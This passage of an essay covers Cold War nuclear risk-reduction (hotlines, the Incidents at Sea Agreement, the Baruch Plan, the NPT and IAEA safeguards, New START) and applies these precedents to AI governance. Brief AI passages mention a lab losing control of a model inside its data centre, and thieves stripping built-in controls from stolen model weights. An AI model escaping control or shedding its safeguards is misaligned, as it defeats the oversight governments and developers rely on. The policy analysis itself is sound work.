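In September 1971 the two governments went further and made an agreement that, according to PNND, a network of legislators who work on disarmament, gave each side three duties. Each would maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, taking whatever measures it considered necessary. It would immediately notify the other of certain events that could lead to nuclear war, such as an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, or unidentified objects on its early warning system. It would also give advance notice of any missile launch that went beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

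The first duty left each country to judge its own safeguards, and nobody could inspect them. The third was easier to check, because a country watching for missiles had a good chance of seeing an unannounced launch. The second was the most useful but the hardest to enforce, because a government that had lost track of a warhead would have to admit it to its main enemy, possibly at the worst point in a crisis.

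### Rules for ships that meet

Through the 1960s American and Soviet crews harassed each other at sea. Ships bumped hulls, aimed weapons in mock attacks and shone searchlights at each other's bridges, while aircraft flew low overhead. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several close passes of the American carrier *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew.

Washington had proposed talks that March, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that the talks then took only two nine-day sessions, because naval staffs held a practical discussion away from political attention. Politicians did help by providing a deadline, President Richard Nixon's visit to Moscow. The two governments announced the visit in the same week as the first session, the U.S. Naval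 Institute notes, and their naval chiefs signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement during the visit, on 25 May 1972.

The rules required ships to stay far enough apart to avoid a collision, keep out of the way of carriers launching aircraft, and signal their movements with agreed codes. Crews could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up another ship's bridge, and pilots could not perform aerobatics overhead. The agreement deliberately set no fixed distance between the two sides' ships and aircraft. Soviet negotiators had wanted one, but the Americans refused. The two navies could still follow and spy on each other, as long as they did it safely.

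*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents between the American and Soviet navies fell from one hundred to forty a year within two years of their 1972 agreement. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, nearly 150 of their warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident between them. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. Pedrozo takes the annual figures from another writer, and they do not show how often the ships met. Relations between the two countries were also improving in 1972, which might have reduced incidents without the agreement. Forty incidents a year is also hard to reconcile with Pedrozo's claim that the agreement "all but eliminated" dangerous behaviour.

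The way the navies handled complaints makes it more plausible that the agreement itself helped. Each navy raised serious complaints with the other through a naval attaché, and delegations from both met privately every year to review the cases. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes how Vice Admiral John Weinel told his team before the first review, in 1973, to take no interest in secrets and to admit that the Russians might sometimes be right. That meeting led to a protocol that extended protection to merchant ships. At a later review, a Soviet admiral admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished.

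The agreement came under strain in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreck, and the US Navy protested under the agreement. The harassment stopped, and at the next review the Soviet delegation made a special effort to restore confidence. One American delegate thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. Violations were also easy to detect, because the captain whom the rule protected was there to see them.

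### Whether the first steps led further

When the two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, Kennedy (1963) called it "a first step" and hoped for "other more encompassing measures". One followed on 5 August, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The Cuban crisis best explains both the hotline agreement and the test ban. Earlier proposals for each had failed, and after October 1962 both leaders had seen how close they could come to a war that neither wanted. The dates make it doubtful that the hotline led to the test ban. Governments had been negotiating over a test ban since 1958, and Kennedy announced new talks in Moscow on 10 June 1963, ten days before the hotline agreement was signed. The line opened on 30 August, after the test ban had been signed. The hotline agreement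 may have helped a little by showing that Moscow would now sign something small without insisting on everything else.

The next eight years also fit a common cause better than a sequence in which each agreement led to the next. The 1971 accident agreement came from the talks on limiting strategic weapons (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, 1971), not from the hotline. The delegations to those talks set up two working groups, one on nuclear accidents and one on improving the hotline, so in this case broad negotiations produced the narrow agreements.

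By 1984, Thomas Schelling, the strategist who had done most to promote the hotline, was disappointed because he had expected many more preparations for calming crises and few had followed. In 1987 Washington and Moscow created the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in each capital staffed around the clock. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that the staff test their link with human contact every two hours. The centres later also carried the notifications that arms control treaties required. This is the clearest case of a narrow arrangement helping a wider one, though the centres helped to run treaties that political leaders had signed for other reasons.

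### Why the practice did not carry over to China

An American official recommended a hotline with China in March 1971, as Washington prepared to reopen relations. He argued that the Chinese could accept it without political conditions, but the two governments did not agree on one until April 1998. In January of that year they had also signed a maritime consultation agreement that required their defence ministries to meet every year to discuss safety at sea. It borrowed much from the US-Soviet model, including private discussions, but left out the system of signals between ships. In 2014, twenty-one Pacific navies, including those of the US and China, committed to a common code. Later that year the two countries added rules against simulated attacks.

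By 2015 the United States and China had on paper most of what had worked with the Soviet Union, but the encounters continued. In an earlier one, in April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. The special consultation on the collision took place five months later. In 2009 two Chinese cargo ships, directed by government vessels, tried to snag a cable towed by the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, then stopped in front of the ship.

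China has also closed the channels when relations were bad, which is when they matter most. It cancelled the maritime consultations in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Pentagon said China had declined its request for a call between the two defence chiefs. Soviet and American naval officers, by contrast, met every year, even when their governments had suspended all other military contacts. The one notable delay came in 1985, when Washington postponed the meeting by six months after a Soviet soldier killed an American officer in East Germany.

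A later article from the U.S. Naval Institute attributes part of the difference to the level at which the agreements were made. The Soviet accord was between governments, while the Chinese ones are between defence ministries, and Beijing has repeatedly ordered its ministry to break off contact. The article also blames publicity, because American and Soviet officers kept infractions quiet, whereas each side now tends to learn about the other's behaviour from social media, and an admiral is less likely to admit a mistake that millions of people have watched. It recommends a new accord between the American and Chinese presidents.

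Pedrozo opposes such an accord. He points out that after 2001 Chinese warships mostly left the harassment to civilian agencies, cargo ships and fishing boats, which rules between navies do not cover. He also expects Beijing to use the negotiations to demand the fixed distance that the Americans had refused the Soviets. His argument that China was not a global naval power and did not deserve equal treatment is weaker now, because China had no aircraft carriers when he wrote and has since built some. He also thought a stronger Chinese navy might come to want free access to other countries' coasts, as the Soviet navy did, but a decade later the Naval Institute saw little prospect of that.

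The dispute over access probably matters more than rank or publicity. The Soviet Union wanted its ships to sail everywhere, so it shared the American interest in safe encounters. China claims a right to restrict foreign military activity within 200 nautical miles of its coast, and the United States rejects that claim. If Beijing wants American ships to leave, making their visits safer works against that aim. Samuel Paparo, who was about to take command of US forces in the region, said that Chinese units had orders to create tense situations in the hope that the Americans would leave. This is an adversary's reading of Chinese motives, but it would also explain why Beijing is sometimes unwilling to answer hotline calls.

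### Applying the precedents to AI

RAND uses the example of the coded locks to argue that the United States may again find it in its own interest to make a competitor safer. It recommends meeting Chinese AI experts now, even without ambitious goals, because later cooperation may depend on those contacts. US officials announced plans for an incident channel before Trump and Xi met in September, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise want the two governments to get into the habit of talking before the first crisis. The naval reviews support this advice, but the Chinese consultations were also meant to become a habit, and Beijing could still cancel them.

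The comparison with locks is the weakest, because a lock adds no explosive power to a warhead, while a method that makes an AI model safer may also make it more capable. RAND gives the example of interpretability, research into what happens inside a model as it works. Its main purpose is to provide evidence that a system is safe, but some of its discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. Such designs would be especially useful to Chinese developers, who have trouble getting advanced chips.

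But a lock can also increase danger by changing how its owner behaves. American officials hesitated to help Pakistan secure its weapons partly because they feared that better control would encourage it to keep them closer to launch. RAND sees the same risk with AI, since an army is more likely to rely on a system that seems dependable. RAND concedes that China's researchers may well discover most of these methods anyway, but thinks even a few months' lead could matter. It therefore prefers subjects such as risk management and incident reporting, on which China has practical experience. These resemble the hotline and the naval rules more than the lock.

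*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* applies Ding's findings to a proposal for "Permissive Action Links for AI", controls that would prevent unauthorised use of a powerful model. Such controls are likely to be complex, so on Ding's account two rivals would need a good deal of trust to develop them together. AI models also differ from warheads, which a government can count and which cannot be copied like computer files. A thief who copies a model's weights may be able to run the copy without the controls.

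The naval rules also have a weakness as a model for AI, because a rival government may not be able to see an AI accident for itself. An American captain who had to swerve knew at once that a Soviet ship had broken the rules. If a Chinese or American laboratory lost control of a model inside its own data centre, its staff might be the only witnesses. The other government would then learn of the accident only if the staff reported it and their own government passed the warning on.

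## From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Locks, hotlines and naval rules left both superpowers free to build as many nuclear weapons as they liked. Governments have also tried to control the technology itself. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed it under an international authority, but the Soviet Union refused. In 1968 the two countries agreed on the more modest Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep their weapons and required every other member to do without them. People who call for "an IAEA for AI" have this treaty in mind, because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites under it. But AI today is in some ways closer to nuclear technology in 1946, when it was new and one country was ahead.

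### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. They were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power authority. They answered less than eight weeks later in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

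The Acheson-Lilienthal Report unanimously rejected the most obvious plan, a ban on atomic bombs policed by inspectors. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, so a country can get most of the way to a bomb through peaceful work alone, and inspectors would have to judge its intentions. One estimate put 300 of them in a single uranium enrichment plant, where they would question staff as well as read the meters. Good engineers would not want such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind the people they were watching, and could hardly search for a type of factory they had never heard of. Worst of all, each country's suspicion that others were cheating would give it a reason to cheat.

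The consultants therefore wanted to take the dangerous work away from nations. A United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own the uranium mines and run the plants that made fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can explode in a bomb. It would also do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine and research, and run safer kinds of reactor under licence. Violations would then be easy to recognise, because anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever they said the uranium was for.

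This depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and on rich deposits being rare. Barnard and colleagues admitted that their problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

They also planned for the possibility that the scheme would fail. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others could seize plants on theirs. It would also "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in another form of the same element to make it useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period for lessons about AI, note that scientists soon criticised this idea and that it has not worked.

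The report said least about the transition to international control. The United States could keep making bombs after the Authority opened and would decide when to stop. Barnard and his colleagues thought the order of the steps would affect whether other countries accepted the plan, but not whether it worked, so they left the order to diplomats.

### Sanctions, the veto and the Soviet reply

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, kept the Authority but left more of the industry in private hands. Its main addition was a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure" punishment. The original report had relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement,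 according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

Baruch wanted no country to be able to veto the punishment of states that broke their promises on atomic energy. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block its decisions, so the Soviet Union could otherwise have protected itself or an ally from any penalty. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls were working and the penalties were in place.

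Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first outlaw atomic weapons, destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six, as the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that June, records. They would consider how to ensure compliance only afterwards, according to OSTI's *international control*, an American government history. Each country would punish its own offenders, and the veto would stay.

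Each side's proposal required the other to take risks first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its uranium resources to a survey while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the plan would make it give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. Gromyko's proposal would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

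Moscow shifted its position slightly in November, when Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov suggested adding permanent international inspection and Stalin agreed, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's archive. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In December the Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Zaidi and Dafoe place this vote in the Security Council, but the Wilson Center's account fits the tally better, since the commission had twelve members and the Council then had eleven. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Council.

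### Why agreement failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. On the American side, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, expected the Soviets to need another one or two decades to build one, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Officials who expected such a long monopoly had little reason to trade it away. The Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949.

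Inspection was also a problem because checks thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed the locations of Soviet plants to American bombers. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the plan's failure to states' reluctance to give up sovereignty, and describes giving up such power as largely symbolic. But Moscow would have had to give up a military secret, the location of its plants.

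The veto, which Baruch made the centre of his case, probably mattered less than he thought. Acheson and others pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, no UN vote would stop its rivals from responding, and the only serious penalty would be war. But Baruch could hardly drop the issue, because he had told the American public so often that it was vital.

The episode is also encouraging, because the United States seriously discussed giving up the most powerful weapon in the world while no other country had it. Two years earlier, such a plan would have sounded absurd. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this willingness to a frightening new technology that arrived just after a terrible war. They also find that support for the plan was shallow. Some backers, including Baruch, wanted international control only on terms that required the United States to give up almost nothing, and they lost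 interest when the Soviet Union rejected those terms. Zaidi and Dafoe think better-organised policymaking would probably not have saved the plan, which would have needed something like a more accommodating Soviet leader or two countries with roughly equal forces.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into the outcome, because this is a single case and most of the good histories cover the American side. They also list ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private companies do most of the development, AI is harder to check from outside, and no event has yet shown the public AI's dangers as Hiroshima showed those of the bomb. A country that can already retaliate after any nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. This could make restraint harder for the leading country than it was in 1946.

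### The bargain of 1968

By the end of 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons. Governments had created the IAEA in 1957, with a much smaller role than the consultants had imagined. It promoted civil nuclear power and inspected particular reactors and materials that governments placed under its checks, but it owned no mines and ran no bomb laboratories.

Washington and Moscow still competed in nearly everything, but neither wanted more countries to have the bomb, and Moscow was especially worried about West Germany. In August 1967 they put forward identical draft treaties. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain,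 France and China.

Article I bars these five from giving nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping any other state make them. Under Article II, all other members agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.

Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of accounts and inspections, on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though each has let the agency inspect some civil sites. No member may export nuclear material, or equipment for processing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards.

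As a reward for countries that renounced nuclear weapons, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. In Article VI, all members undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The countries without nuclear weapons had insisted on a promise of this kind, but the article sets no deadline and does not require the negotiations to produce a result.

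Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty was originally to last 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so the states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Safeguards work much like an audit. A country divides its nuclear sites into areas and records every delivery of material to each area and every removal from it. Its government sends the records to the IAEA. At intervals, usually once a year, the operator stops work and measures everything on hand, and inspectors check the measurements. The agency then compares what should be there with what is there:

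material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − removals) − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 1,000 and ships out 950 should have 250 kilograms left. If the staff find 249, the missing kilogram may be stuck in the pipes, reflect small weighing errors, or have gone to a bomb programme. Inspectors therefore check whether the gap is larger than measurement errors would explain.

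They also need to know how large a gap would be dangerous. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a first bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA checks material more often if a country could quickly turn it into a weapon, about once a month for separated plutonium compared with once a year for natural uranium.

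Between visits, cameras record the stores and seals show whether anyone has opened a container, so inspectors do not have to measure everything again. Power reactors are fairly easy to audit because inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. A large plant that separates plutonium from used fuel is much harder to audit. If it handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs by the agency's figures.

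An audit can cover only the material that a country admits to having. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq, a treaty member in apparently good standing, had been running a secret programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. It enriched uranium partly by a method that the Americans had used during the Second World War and then abandoned. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, which binds only the countries that accept it and lets inspectors visit more places there at short notice and take dust samples that can reveal undeclared work.

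If the IAEA's board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the case to the Security Council. The five nuclear-weapon states can each veto action there, so the treaty left in place the veto power that Baruch had wanted to remove.

### The treaty's record

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, according to Outlook India's *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. South Sudan has not joined either, but it is not suspected of seeking nuclear weapons.

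The count of 191 includes North Korea because the members have never settled whether it properly left. It joined in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Their analysis suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When they asked to see two more sites, North Korea announced that it would withdraw, then suspended the decision a day before it was due to take effect. It announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a weapon in October 2006. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until 2006. The inspections had produced evidence of undeclared plutonium, but they could not make the government stop.

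In 1963 Kennedy feared that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There are nine today. Together they had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them Russian or American, according to figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Kennedy wanted a test ban, which gave him reason to choose alarming numbers, but few people in 1963 would have expected only nine nuclear powers six decades later.

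Members review the treaty about every five years and adopt final documents by consensus. They have not agreed on one since 2010, as Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) reports. The latest conference ended without agreement in New York on 22 May 2026 after four weeks, although negotiators had weakened the text to win consensus. They had removed mentions of Iran's "non-compliance" and North Korea's nuclear programme, as well as a direct call for the United States and Russia to replace New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February.

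Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the lack of a final document on a deadlock over Iran, and thinks such conferences should not focus on regional issues. The United States accused Iran of keeping inspectors out of nuclear sites bombed in 2025, and Iran accused the United States of obstructing the talks. Jiji Press puts more weight on disagreement over disarmament. In November, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found members still divided over disarmament, proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy, the three parts of the 1968 bargain. The treaty remains in force, although experts cited by Geo News think it has lost some legitimacy.

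### Why so few states have the bomb

The small number of nuclear-armed states does not prove that the Non-Proliferation Treaty works, since most countries that joined had no prospect of building a bomb. The treaty's effect is harder to judge for countries that had the money and engineers to build one.

American and Soviet self-interest explains many of these cases. The superpowers had leverage over the allies most able to build weapons and were willing to use it. South Korea and Taiwan both gave up weapons work under American pressure. Security guarantees also explain some of the cases, because Japan and West Germany could rely on American nuclear forces and had less need of their own. But Britain and France built bombs despite being American allies, and neutral Sweden studied a bomb for years and gave it up without any formal guarantee.

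Inspection seems to have helped most where governments had already begun to trust each other. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run suspicious nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's sites, and joined the treaty later in the decade. The effect of norms is the hardest to isolate. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991, when it wanted to end its isolation, but the threats on its borders were also fading. Only one country has announced that it was leaving in 56 years, which suggests that membership has acquired some value of its own. Superpower interest probably did the most, because it influenced the countries that could really have built weapons, and inspection then allowed their neighbours to believe their promises not to build them.

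India refused to join largely because the treaty divides the world into states that may have nuclear weapons and states that may not, depending on whether they had tested one by an arbitrary date. The five states allowed to have them can answer that an equal right to the bomb would have made everyone less safe, including states that didn't build one but whose neighbours might have. This is a good defence of Article II, but it does not excuse the five for doing so little about Article VI. The number of warheads has fallen far below the roughly 70,000 of the mid-1980s, mainly because Washington and Moscow made their own agreements and the Cold War ended. Some of the five are now expanding their arsenals. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

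### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, wrote that the most powerful AI systems would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the following month. Copying the agency would be easier than reaching the political agreement it would depend on. The IAEA gained the right to inspect entire countries only after the superpowers had agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, so an AI agency would need its own political agreement.

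An AI agency would also need something to count. Advanced chips are the best substitute for fissile material, because they are physical objects, only a few companies can make them, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. The agency could keep a register of large data centres and check their chips against sales records, much as nuclear inspectors check fuel assemblies. But what the chips are used for matters more than how many there are. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report avoided this problem with uranium by proposing that only an international authority be allowed to mine it. No government could restrict chips in this way, because hospitals, banks and film studios also use them. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips had been used for, and the methods for doing so are still immature.

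The amount of computing needed to train a dangerous model would also change. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics and changes slowly, while developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. A limit that caught every dangerous model this year might miss some next year. Counting chips also would not reveal a stolen copy of a finished model. AI is therefore harder to control through its materials than the consultants' uranium was, but easier than a weapon made from something as common as clay would have been.

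The obvious equivalent of the peaceful benefits in Article IV is access to advanced models, together with chips and training for local engineers. Poorer countries might value this more than earlier ones valued reactors. But a model that helps design medicines may also help design poisons, whereas a country can get electricity from a reactor without learning how to build a bomb. Suppliers could keep the model on their own computers and block dangerous requests, but then they could cut off the customer at any time. If they handed over a copy with built-in safeguards, the customer might remove the safeguards, as chemists might have recovered bomb fuel from denatured uranium. American policy towards China already conflicts with the principle behind Article IV, since the November 2026 rule restricts even renting chips abroad.

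A disarmament promise is even harder to imagine. The leading countries might agree to stop training models above some level of capability, or to put the most dangerous work under international management, as the 1946 report proposed for atomic explosives. Other countries have seen the nuclear powers keep their weapons despite Article VI, and would probably want a deadline and a way to check compliance. The leading countries would be giving up more than the nuclear powers were asked to, because their companies sell AI to the public, while nuclear warheads have no commercial market.

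A rule modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cutoff might give special status to every country that had trained a frontier model by a set date, which would include the United States and China. Beijing might prefer that to anything like the Baruch Plan, because it would treat China as an equal while it was still behind. But special status may not be enough to persuade a government to join. China and France both qualified for it in 1968, and both stayed out of the treaty until 1992.

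Countries in the second group would have different reasons to accept or refuse. A small state that buys all its AI from abroad would give up little by promising not to build frontier models, if it trusts its suppliers. India, which refused second rank in 1968 and has a large software industry, would be much harder to persuade. Britain, France, Japan and South Korea have their own AI companies. If they renounced frontier models, those companies would lose business and their governments would lose military options. Japan and South Korea accepted second rank in nuclear weapons with an American guarantee of their defence. The closest equivalent in AI would be a promise that they could always use the best American models, but no president can easily bind the next one to keep it.

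## Arms limits with and without inspection

IAEA inspectors mostly visit civilian plants. When two rivals use inspections to verify limits on their weapons, each side's inspectors have to enter the other's military bases and look at arms their own country might one day face. Governments have sometimes avoided this by agreeing to a ban without inspections, as in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. By contrast, the New START treaty of 2010 let American and Russian officers count the warheads on each other's missiles.

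### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans members from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. It has more than 180 members but no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto.

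The United States could accept this because Nixon had already renounced such weapons in 1969. He did so partly because his advisers saw little use for them in a country with nuclear weapons. The United States therefore gave up little by joining a treaty that held others to the same policy, even if nobody could check their compliance.

The Soviet Union, which had helped write the treaty, expanded its own programme soon after signing. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made vaccines and medicines. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that about 60,000 people worked on the programme at its peak. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials doubted this but had no right to visit the city. Western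 governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

Inspectors might also have missed the biological weapons programme, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated over a system of declarations and visits, until the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would expose the country's biological defence work and its drug companies' commercial secrets.

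### How New START counted warheads

New START took effect in February 2011 and gave the United States and Russia seven years to get down to 1,550 warheads each on deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Each country could deploy up to 700 of these missiles and bombers and have up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, including those not deployed. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that each bomber counted as one warhead, though it could carry 16 to 20, because both countries normally kept bomber weapons in storage and inspectors would have found none on the aircraft to count.

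The two governments first told each other the number, types and locations of their weapons, including how many warheads were on each missile. Every missile had its own identifying mark, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory at Votkinsk. Each side could then make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed weapons.

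Inspectors visiting a missile base chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, the shells that each protect a single warhead on its way down through the atmosphere. The hosts could cover the vehicles to hide their design, but NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* notes that each needed its own cover, so the inspectors could still count them.

Even with only ten visits a year, inspectors had a good chance of detecting large-scale cheating among hundreds of missiles. If a country had secretly overloaded one missile in ten, and inspectors used each visit to check one missile at random, they would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one violation within a year (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A government that wanted an advantage large enough to matter would have had to take that risk every year.

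The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* describes inspections as a way to confirm the data that the United States and Russia exchanged, with satellites as a further check. By February 2018 the two countries had made 252 inspections and exchanged more than 14,700 notifications, according to the Arms Control Association. That number of inspections equals the maximum the treaty allowed over seven years. At that time Russia declared 1,444 warheads and the United States 1,350. Russia was still dissatisfied with how the United States had converted some submarine launchers and bombers to remove them from the count.

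### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States and Russia extended the treaty by five years in February 2021, but inspections did not resume. On 8 August 2022, less than six months after invading Ukraine, Russia barred US inspectors from its sites. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia's foreign ministry said Washington wanted to resume inspections on terms that created "unilateral advantages for the United States".

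In January 2023 the State Department declared that Russia was violating the New START treaty by refusing inspections. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department thought Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022 and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant. Putin suspended Russia's participation three weeks after the declaration. From 1 June the United States stopped sending Russia notifications about its missiles and launchers, according to *US Will No Longer Alert Russia to Any Missile Changes*.

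For nearly six years before it expired, New START had limits but no inspections. Satellites can see silos and submarines, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, said American intelligence could still tell whether Russia was complying. She also thought the legal limits themselves had held back a Russian build-up. The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* adds that Washington never accused Russia of exceeding the limits, which is true but makes the 2023 finding sound firmer than it was.

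In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's deployment limits for a year after the treaty expired. Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump posted that day that he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (Antonov, Trevelyan and Landay, 2026) treated the post as a refusal. Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said his country would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

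Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, complained that New START left out Russia's shorter-range tactical nuclear weapons and wanted any new agreement to deal with China's growing arsenal. His objections were mostly about scope. New START was narrow and, until 2020, well verified, but in fifteen years it had not led to limits on other weapons or other countries, and those omissions became a reason not to keep it going.

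### Trump, Xi and Putin in Shenzhen

The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* reports that the United States had sent Russia and China "detailed proposals" on possible first steps before Trump claimed in May to have discussed arms control in Beijing. On 19 November, Trump met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen, the first time the three had met as a group.

Trump, Xi and Putin talked for just over an hour and issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan and Gorbachev had used the same wording in 1985. The three also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but gave no dates. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball,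 who directs the Arms Control Association, welcomed the reaffirmation but wanted "much more than rhetoric".

China refuses to accept limits partly because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*, gives estimates of more than 600 warheads for China and more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Beijing wants those two countries to make large cuts first. Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis, which would build confidence much as the old hotline did. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), he also called for adherence to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article VI of that treaty already commits all three countries to negotiate on disarmament.

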